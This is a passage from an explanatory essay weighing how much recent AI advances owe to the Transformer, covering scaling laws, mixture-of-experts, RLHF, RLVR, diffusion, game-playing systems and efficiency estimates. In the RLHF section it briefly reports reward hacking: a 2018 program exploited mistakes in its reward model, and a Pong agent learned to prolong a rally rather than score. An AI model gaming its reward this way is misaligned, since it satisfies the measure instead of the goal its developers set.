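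The 2020 error came largely from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for one fixed length and also used the losses from partway through to represent shorter runs. Halfway through such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to stop there, and short runs looked less effective than they are. The effect was greatest for large models on small compute budgets. As a result, the best model for a small budget seemed smaller than it was, and the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

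In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it cost little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. The rule leaves out the cost of using the model after training, so developers now train small models on far more tokens than it recommends. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version.

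A scaling law describes a regularity in how networks learn, not a component of a network, and its formula has no term for attention. Its constants must be fitted again for each design, as Beck and colleagues did for xLSTM. In 2020, the Transformer contributed a design that people were willing to enlarge until the law mattered commercially.

### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts was first developed to reduce interference, where improving a network at one subtask tends to make it worse at another. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues replaced the single network with several small ones, called experts, and a gating network that assigned each expert a probability of handling a given example. Training raised an expert's probability whenever its error was below the weighted average of the experts' errors, so the experts came to specialise.

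They tested this on two acoustic measurements of four vowels, spoken by 75 people. Each expert could only draw a straight line between classes. Mixtures of four or eight experts took about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target error, while ordinary networks with about as many parameters took 2,200 to 2,400. All of them classified 90% of the test examples correctly, so the benefit was faster learning. Every expert still had to run on every training example.

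In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made two changes that turned the idea into a way of saving computation. They used the mixture as one layer of a larger network, as David Eigen and two co-workers had done in 2013, and they ran only the few experts with the highest scores.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a layer has four experts and uses two per token. The token's vector is (1, 2), and the router has learned one vector for each expert. Each expert's score is the dot product of its vector and the token's. The router keeps the two highest scores and applies a softmax to them.

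| Expert | Router's vector | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 4) |
| C | (2, −1) | 0 | 0 | not computed |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 4) = (2.92, 1.08). The layer stores the parameters of four experts but runs only two. The router learns along with the rest of the network, since training raises expert A's score if giving A more weight would have lowered the loss.

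Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those that do slightly better at first receive more text, improve faster and receive still more. Jacobs and colleagues had seen something similar in 1991, when only two or three of their experts stayed in use. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for uneven use. Without it, the busiest expert received 18 times the average load and the model's perplexity was 39.8; with it, the busiest received about 1.1 times the average and perplexity was 35.6. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of words the model is hesitating between.)

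Their mixture of experts sat between two LSTM layers. On a standard collection of news sentences, a network with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than networks that did the same amount of computation per word. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, the reduction reached 39% with 65,536 experts, but shrank when they doubled the number of experts.

The LSTM made this design somewhat awkward. GPUs work inefficiently when each expert receives only a small share of the tokens in a batch, so the engineers waited for the lower LSTM to finish the whole text and then sent all its positions through the experts together. They could not have done this if the experts had been inside the recurrent update itself. A Transformer's feed-forward network already processes all positions at once, so engineers can simply replace it with experts.

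They still took three years to do it on a large scale. Fedus, Dean and Zoph write in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) that there was relatively little work on the method after 2017 because researchers were concentrating on the Transformer. So the Transformer probably held mixture-of-experts back in the short run. Google revived the method in 2020 with GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters. It followed in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters and used one expert per token. That model learned quickly but did poorly when Google fine-tuned it on tests that need reasoning.

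In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind fitted scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models and found that their advantage over ordinary models shrank with size. They extrapolated that it would disappear once a model used as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 900 billion parameters. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that keeping the amount of data fixed could understate the advantage.

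Sebastian Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025) that models with published parameters "more or less converged" on mixture-of-experts that year.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |
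| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion |

In both Qwen models, most of the experts sit beside recurrent layers again, much as they did in January 2017.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Learning from human feedback has an even clearer claim to a separate origin. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) appeared on arXiv on 12 June 2017 at 17:23 UTC. The Transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, appeared there about half an hour later, so neither group could have built on the other's paper.

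In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. This works well when a game keeps score, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip. People can easily say which of two attempts looks better, though. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting between one and two seconds and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives the moments in the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

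P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted rewards total R₁ = 3 for the first clip and R₂ = 1 for the second, the predicted probability P that a person prefers the first is 0.88. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.12, or 2.1, and training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. P depends only on the difference between the totals, much as the difference between two players' chess ratings is used to predict results. The program then practises to earn more predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new attempts.

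On simulated robots, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the task's true reward. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The program did better at the driving game Enduro than a program trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. However, it never finished the first level of Q*bert. The comparisons for one game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

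People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of people playing to the comparisons. The resulting program beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but in some cases it exploited mistakes in the reward model.

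The networks in the 2017 experiments were tiny by present standards. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari had four small convolutional layers. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler also applied the method to a recurrent translation network. They trained a reward model on human ratings of 800 translations and used it to improve the network by over one BLEU point. OpenAI first applied the comparison method to a Transformer language model in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used it on a version of GPT-2. Their reward model gives a whole passage one score instead of adding up scores for each moment, but the preference formula is the same.

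### FLAN and InstructGPT

Instruction tuning is the one advance on this list that began on large Transformers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google started from a 137-billion-parameter Transformer trained only to predict text. They took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and judging the mood of a review, and rewrote the examples as instructions, with about ten wordings per dataset. To see whether the model, called FLAN, could follow instructions for unfamiliar kinds of task, they sorted the datasets into 12 types and always tested it on a type they had left out of its training.

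FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples in the prompt. A control experiment indicates that the instructions themselves mattered. On four types of unseen task, the average score was 55.2 after training with instructions and 37.3 after training on the same data without them. However, instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. A year later, another Google team used about 1,800 tasks and improved Transformers as small as 80 million parameters, which suggests that the method does not need very large models.

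Putting many tasks into words was not a new idea either. In 2018, Bryan McCann and colleagues at Salesforce had trained a single network to do ten language tasks, all phrased as questions. The network combined LSTM layers with self-attention.

InstructGPT joined instruction tuning to RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described three stages:

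1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 trained on those.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict them.
3. The language model practised on about 31,000 more prompts to earn more of the predicted reward.

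People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on FLAN's data. Public datasets consist mostly of tasks with short, definite answers, while customers usually wanted the model to write or brainstorm something. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took under 2% of the compute used in GPT-3's original training.

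This recipe only needs a network that assigns probabilities to text, so it doesn't require attention. In 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released an instruction-tuned version of Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with no attention layers.

### Rewards from a checker

RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a version of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which it had introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives each a reward, for example 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it isn't. The training signal for answer i is

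A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers get a signal of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, including the reasoning tokens. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves one problem in a thousand would get at least one right answer in a group of eight less than 1% of the time.

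DeepSeek applied this to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and reported the results in its January 2025 paper on R1. For a version called R1-Zero, the researchers gave the model no written examples of reasoning and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for R1 itself the researchers first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and later added rewards based on human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. By DeepSeek's estimate, the R1 training cost $294,000, compared with about $5 million for the final training run of V3. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

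According to *The State Of LLMs 2025*, nearly every major developer released a reasoning model after R1. Researchers also made many small fixes to GRPO, such as dropping questions on which every answer earns the same reward. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, used a second language model to grade the steps of a proof and reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition. Such grading extends the method to answers that no simple program can check, but it again relies on a learned judge, which can be wrong.

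People disagree about how much RLVR adds to the model it starts from. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. A team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and reported that it solved some problems the original model never solved in any number of attempts. If Yue's result holds for large models and long training, it supports the one-breakthrough view, because the ability would already have been in the pre-trained Transformer, though a user who asks a question once still gets a much better answer after RLVR.

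Training a text model with rewards from a program that checks its output dates back to at least 2017. In August of that year, Victor Zhong, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher presented *Seq2SQL*, an LSTM that turned questions into database queries. They ran each query and gave a reward of 1 for the right result, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for a query that would not run. Training with these rewards raised the share of correct results by about two percentage points, to 59.4%.

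RLVR has also worked on networks that use little ordinary attention. In June 2025 MiniMax released M1, built on its hybrid model from January. The reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 GPUs and cost about $535,000. M1 scored 86% on the same AIME problems, a little above the original R1.

### Independent origins and later dependence

Four of these five advances worked on other kinds of network first, so they did not grow out of the Transformer, but they all became widely used on large Transformers. Reinforcement learning from a checker added two points to an LSTM in 2017 and 55 points to a Transformer in 2025. Someone who counts one breakthrough could fairly argue that only the 2025 result would have been called a breakthrough.

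But the systems in that comparison differ in almost every way. Seq2SQL was a small network that had not been trained to predict web text, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens before its reinforcement learning began. The methods may need a capable pre-trained model rather than a Transformer. M1 is good evidence for this, because it kept only an eighth of the ordinary attention and still benefited greatly from RLVR. Falcon Mamba shows the same for instruction tuning, although at a much smaller scale.

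Pre-training also worked on LSTMs. In January 2018, five months before OpenAI's first GPT, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder presented ULMFiT, an LSTM that learned to predict Wikipedia text and was then trained further on a particular task. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. So even without the Transformer, researchers already had the main steps of the later recipe, which were to train a model to predict a lot of text and then adjust it with examples or rewards.

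They lacked a recurrent model good enough for the later steps to work well, which brings the argument back to Gwern and Christiano. If the field would have built one within a few years, the Transformer only gave RLHF and RLVR an earlier start. If that would have taken decades, both methods historically depended heavily on the Transformer, even though engineers can now apply them to other networks.

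## Diffusion models and game-playing systems

RLHF and RLVR became valuable on large Transformers, but diffusion models and game-playing systems achieved leading results before either field adopted the architecture. These two fields are therefore the hardest to reconcile with the claim that every advance since 2017 applies one architectural idea.

### Learning to remove noise

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea of diffusion from physics. They added noise to data in many small steps until only noise remained, then trained a model to reverse each step. The steps have to be small so that the reverse of each one follows a bell curve, and the model only has to learn the curve's centre and spread.

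Most later image generators build on the version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. If x₀ is a picture and ε is random noise of the same size, the noisy picture after t steps is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 steps. Halfway through it is about 0.08, so the result is 0.28 times the picture plus 0.96 times the noise. The network receives x_t and the step number and has to work out the noise. Its loss is

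L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its noise is −1. Halfway through, its value is 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96, or −0.82. If the network estimates the noise as −0.8, the squared error is only 0.04. But removing all of that estimated noise at once would give a pixel value of −0.19, which is nowhere near 0.5.

The program generates a picture gradually, starting from pure noise and running the network 1,000 times. After each run, it subtracts a small part of the noise the network estimated (about 1% halfway through the process), rescales the result slightly and adds a little fresh noise.

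Any network whose output is the same size as its input can serve as ε_θ. In 2015, two years before the Transformer, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used small fully connected networks for simple data and convolutional networks for images, and wrote that a wide range of function-fitting techniques would work.

### From convolutional networks to Diffusion Transformers

According to Ho and colleagues, nobody had previously shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. Their network was a U-Net, which uses convolutions to shrink a picture's representation in stages and then enlarge it. They borrowed from the Transformer by adding self-attention at one of the stages and using its sine pattern to encode the step number.

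"Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Its best model scored 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, ahead of most earlier models. The loss derived from theory gave each step a different weight, and a model trained with that loss scored 13.51. Most of the improvement from 13.51 to 3.17 came from simplifying the loss by dropping those weights, with the network unchanged.

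Two years later Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a Transformer and called the result a Diffusion Transformer, or DiT. A ready-made convolutional network first compresses a picture 256 pixels square into a 32 × 32 grid. The DiT cuts the grid into 256 small squares and processes them like words. Peebles and Xie took their noise schedule from ADM, an earlier U-Net model. These are the FID scores they reported on ImageNet, which are not comparable with scores on CIFAR-10:

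| Model | Main network | 256 pixels, unguided | 256 pixels, guided | 512 pixels, unguided | 512 pixels, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, with upsampling | U-Net | 7.49 | 3.94 | 9.96 | 3.85 |
| LDM-4 | U-Net | 10.56 | 3.60 | – | – |
| DiT-XL/2 | Transformer | 9.62 | 2.27 | 12.03 | 3.04 |

Guidance makes a picture fit its label more closely. In the DiT's version, the program estimates the noise once with the label and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. This lowered the DiT's FID from 9.62 to 2.27, a much larger change than replacing the U-Net produced anywhere in the table. Without guidance, ADM scored better than the DiT at both picture sizes, although it used five or six times as much computation per step. StyleGAN-XL, a convolutional generator that doesn't use diffusion, scored 2.30 on the smaller pictures and 2.41 on the larger ones, where it beat the DiT.

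The better argument for the Transformer was how it scaled. Peebles and Xie trained 12 DiTs and found that FID fell steadily as computation per step rose. Extra denoising steps could not make up for a smaller network. One model scored worse than a larger one even with five times as much computation per image. But Peebles and Xie didn't train a matching series of U-Nets, so the experiment can't show that U-Nets scale worse.

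Most developers of large generators adopted the diffusion transformer (DiT). *Generative Models* (2026), a survey, describes DiTs as a dominant family and names OpenAI's video generator Sora and the Stable Diffusion 3 series as examples. Nearly all large image and video generators now work on compressed representations, as the DiT did.

Diffusion is also used for text. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that researchers in China released in February 2025, hides random words instead of adding numerical noise, and a Transformer fills them in over several rounds. LLaDA drops left-to-right generation but keeps the Transformer, although *The Post-Transformer Era*, an online commentary, lists text diffusion among the architectures competing to replace the Transformer.

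In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024) also list protein design, new materials and weather forecasting among the uses of diffusion. That range is a reason to question the alignment researcher John Wentworth's view that diffusion opens up too few new kinds of application to rank with the Transformer.

### Tree search in Go and chess

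A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, which gives nearly four billion ways to play the next four moves, so no program can examine every possible continuation of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, which narrowed the search with two kinds of network. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search could skip most moves and stop well before the end of the game. Both were convolutional networks that treated the board as a 19-by-19 image. DeepMind trained AlphaGo first on human games and then on games against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

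AlphaZero learned without human games and used one network for both jobs. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network turns a position s into a list of move probabilities p and an expected result v. The search then tries out many lines of play. At each turn it favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have had few visits. The share of visits each move receives gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training lowers

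(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search finds a flaw in the first and returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The second part of the loss is then 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search. So the network learns to suggest immediately what the search took many trials to find, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

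Convolution suits Go because the rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well because a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero still used convolution for chess. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

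The same design, with nearly the same settings, also worked for shogi (Japanese chess), a result the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls surprising. DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game. Even so, the Transformer was not the only network in 2017 that suited several tasks, although three board games are a much narrower range than text, speech and proteins.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

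OpenAI built OpenAI Five, its best-known game player, on an LSTM. The system played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each see only part of the map. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it learned by playing against current and older versions of itself. It used no tree search. OpenAI trained it with PPO and later used PPO for the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT, so the same training rule has worked on both an LSTM and a Transformer.

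In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though opponents abandoned over two-fifths of the games it won.

The LSTM held 84% of the network's 159 million parameters, or about 134 million, which is above the size at which Gwern said LSTMs flounder. Training took about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 3,000 times as much as the big Transformer of 2017. This is decent evidence that a large LSTM could make use of a lot of compute, but only on this kind of task. Berner and colleagues wrote that they had set many details for historical reasons without fully testing them, and they reported no comparison with a Transformer.

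AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, combined several designs. DeepMind (2019) described a "transformer torso" that processes the list of visible units, followed by a deep LSTM that carries information through the game. Attention suits the units because their number changes and their order has no meaning. A pointer network, an attention-based design from 2015, selects which units should act.

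In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) added the parts of their program, AlphaStar, one at a time and measured how often it beat the game's strongest built-in opponent.

| Version | Games won |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| With action delays | 7% |
| With a pointer network as well | 36% |
| With a Transformer as well | 71% |
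| With links between the units and the map as well | 87% |

The Transformer gave the largest gain in percentage points, but the pointer network's gain was nearly as large, and adding the parts in another order might have changed the size of each gain. These versions were trained only to imitate human players, and the trial never removed the LSTM.

The full program ranked above 84% of human players after training by imitation alone. DeepMind then kept the same architecture and trained the program by reinforcement learning against a league of opponents, some designed to exploit its weaknesses, and it rose above 99.8% of players.

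### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a Transformer could play chess with no search of its own. They collected 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds per move estimating the chance of winning after every legal move. A single processor would have needed over 24 years to produce the 15.3 billion estimates. They trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, and in a game it plays the move it scores highest.

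The Transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It still depended on search, which Stockfish had done in advance to produce the training data. Stockfish also helped a little during games. When the Transformer gave all its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, it tended to switch between plans, so the researchers had Stockfish confirm the assessment and choose among the five.

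Their tournament included Leela Chess Zero, an open project based on AlphaZero, in a version with a convolutional network.

| Program | Network | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | Transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero, value network | convolutional | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, value network | convolutional | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added over 400 points to each convolutional program, and Leela's network beat the Transformer even without search. These results are hard to compare because the programs learned from different data and only the convolutional ones could use the history of the game. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a smaller Transformer and a convolutional network on the same data. The Transformer solved 83% of a set of chess puzzles and the convolutional network solved 17%, but they had hardly tuned the convolutional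 network and expected a specialised version to do much better.

Leela's developers have since switched to Transformers, using a design they presented in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). One of their networks, BT4, treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 learned through the same kind of self-play and tree search as AlphaZero, and its policy network plays at grandmaster level without search. In a small test, that network won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

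*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) identifies Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess program. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, a classical method that discards lines of play once it can prove them worse than another, and a small specialised network helps it evaluate positions.

### Objective, search and architecture

Designers of these systems make at least three choices: the network's architecture, the training objective that determines what the network learns to do, and the search or generation method that determines how a program uses the network's outputs.

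| System | Training objective | Method when in use | Main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' diffusion model | estimate added noise | remove noise step by step | convolutional |
| Diffusion Transformer | estimate added noise | remove noise step by step | Transformer |
| AlphaZero | match the search and predict the result | tree search | convolutional |
| Leela's BT4 | match the search and predict the result | tree search, or none | Transformer |
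| OpenAI Five | earn reward in self-play | no search | LSTM |
| AlphaStar | imitate people, then win against a league | no search | Transformer, LSTM and pointer network |
| Ruoss and colleagues' model | predict Stockfish's estimates | almost no search | Transformer |

The choices affect each other. Alpha-beta search needs a fast network because it evaluates many positions, which is a good reason for Stockfish not to use a large Transformer. But in both diffusion and chess, developers replaced a convolutional network with a Transformer and kept the other two choices nearly unchanged. They could hardly have done this if diffusion or self-play with search were just an application of the Transformer.

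The convergence is still evidence for the one-breakthrough view, because researchers in fields as different as image generation and chess switched to the same design when they already had good convolutional systems. Even early text-to-image systems built around U-Nets depended on the Transformer. Stable Diffusion, for example, used one from the start to process the user's prompt.

Some of the convergence may be due to convenience, though. Peebles and Xie argued that a standard architecture would let diffusion models use training recipes from other fields. That is a good reason to switch even if a U-Net developed with as much effort would do equally well. They also concluded that the U-Net's structure was "not crucial" to diffusion, which suggests that the method doesn't depend heavily on any one network.

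Later adoption of the Transformer also doesn't show where an idea came from. Diffusion dates from 2015 and AlphaGo from 2016, so neither could have originated in a paper published in 2017. The Transformer may well deserve credit for how good today's video generators are, but that would show the size of its effect, not that diffusion came from it. The best candidate for a single idea behind all the systems in the table is the deep neural network, which is older than the Transformer and as much a part of AlphaGo as of GPT-3.

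## How much of the gain in efficiency belongs to the Transformer

The Transformer's effect is easiest to measure in language models, because researchers have trained both Transformers and older networks to predict text and can compare their losses. Two groups have used such comparisons to estimate the Transformer's share of the improvement in training methods since the early 2010s. One group estimated about 20% and the other 72%.

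### A gain that depends on the budget

People usually quote a compute-equivalent gain as one number, as if a better method saved the same proportion of compute in every training run. But the saving can depend on the size of the run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If a model trained with the old method uses compute C, a model trained with the new method reaches the same loss with compute

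C / f(C)

Their own measurements give an example. For each kind of network, they fitted the lowest loss it could reach with compute C to the formula

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute they used.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| "Retro" Transformer, with parts in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

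On these curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 5.26. A modern Transformer needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to do the same, so f(10¹⁶) is about 7. With 10¹⁷ FLOP, the LSTM's loss is 4.78, and the Transformer matches it with 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so f(10¹⁷) is about 14.

The gain grows because the two values of α differ. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, compared with about 1.5 for the speech models of Droppo and Elibol. The two Transformers have nearly the same α, so the changes engineers made to the design after 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

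### An estimate from published results

The figure of 20% comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. (This is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, not the Ho who worked on diffusion models.) They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. They then let every parameter and every token become more effective with each passing year:

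N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

The fit determines a and b. If newer models have lower losses than their size and data would predict, the difference counts as progress in methods. In the preferred version of the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though they did not directly observe a gain that large.

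To isolate the Transformer's effect, "Algorithmic progress in language models" multiplied the predicted loss of all 103 Transformers in its data by one constant, which lowered it by 4.6%. On the paper's fitted constants, doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 1.5%, so the Transformer was worth roughly three doublings. The median estimate of its compute-equivalent gain was 7.2.

Gains from separate improvements are supposed to multiply, so their shares of a total have to be worked out in logarithms. If one change saves a factor of 10 and another a factor of 100, the total is 1,000 and the shares are one third and two thirds. For the Transformer, Ho and colleagues rounded the numbers and got

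log 7 / log 20,000 = 1.95 / 9.90 ≈ 20%

or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The 95% range for the gain ran from 3.3 to 45.7, which corresponds to shares from 12% to 38%.

They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed. The rate differed markedly before and after the start of 2017, but only slightly when they used other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020. They did not consider this strong evidence of a sharp acceleration.

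### An estimate from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own networks, starting with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each part of a layer | Normalising its output | 1.87 |
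| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sine pattern | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a nonlinear rule for the feed-forward network | GeLU, an earlier rule | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | The 2017 schedule | under 1.05 |

They then restored several older parts at once in a model called the Retro Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was measured at 1.33 times. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

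Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The comparison depends on how it is measured, though. The 1.33 comes from the fitted curves, while the individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

For the scaling curves, they trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on web text. They extended the curves to the budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP on the trend line they used for notable models. Their revised figures divide the total gain like this:

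| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 8.12 | 100% |

The Chinchilla correction also becomes more valuable with scale. Its recipe for dividing compute between model size and data is about as good as the one it replaced near 10²⁰ FLOP, and increasingly better above that. So the two changes that account for 88% of the gain are both worth much more in a large run than in a small one. The first version of the study, from November 2025, had a larger total gain, 6,930, but these two changes made up almost the same share of it (89%).

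### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from confusion about what the earlier study found. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues credited the change from LSTM to Transformer with a 60-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2. The 60 probably comes from an earlier result that Ho and colleagues quote, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That system was an LSTM without attention, so the comparison covers three years of improvements, including attention. If the gain were 61-fold instead of 7-fold, the Transformer's share would be about 41%.

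The two studies also use different totals, but most of their disagreement is about how much compute the Transformer saves. Measured in logarithms, the Transformer's 352-fold saving is 59% of the 22,000-fold total in one study, while its 7-fold saving is 24% of the 3,360-fold total in the other.

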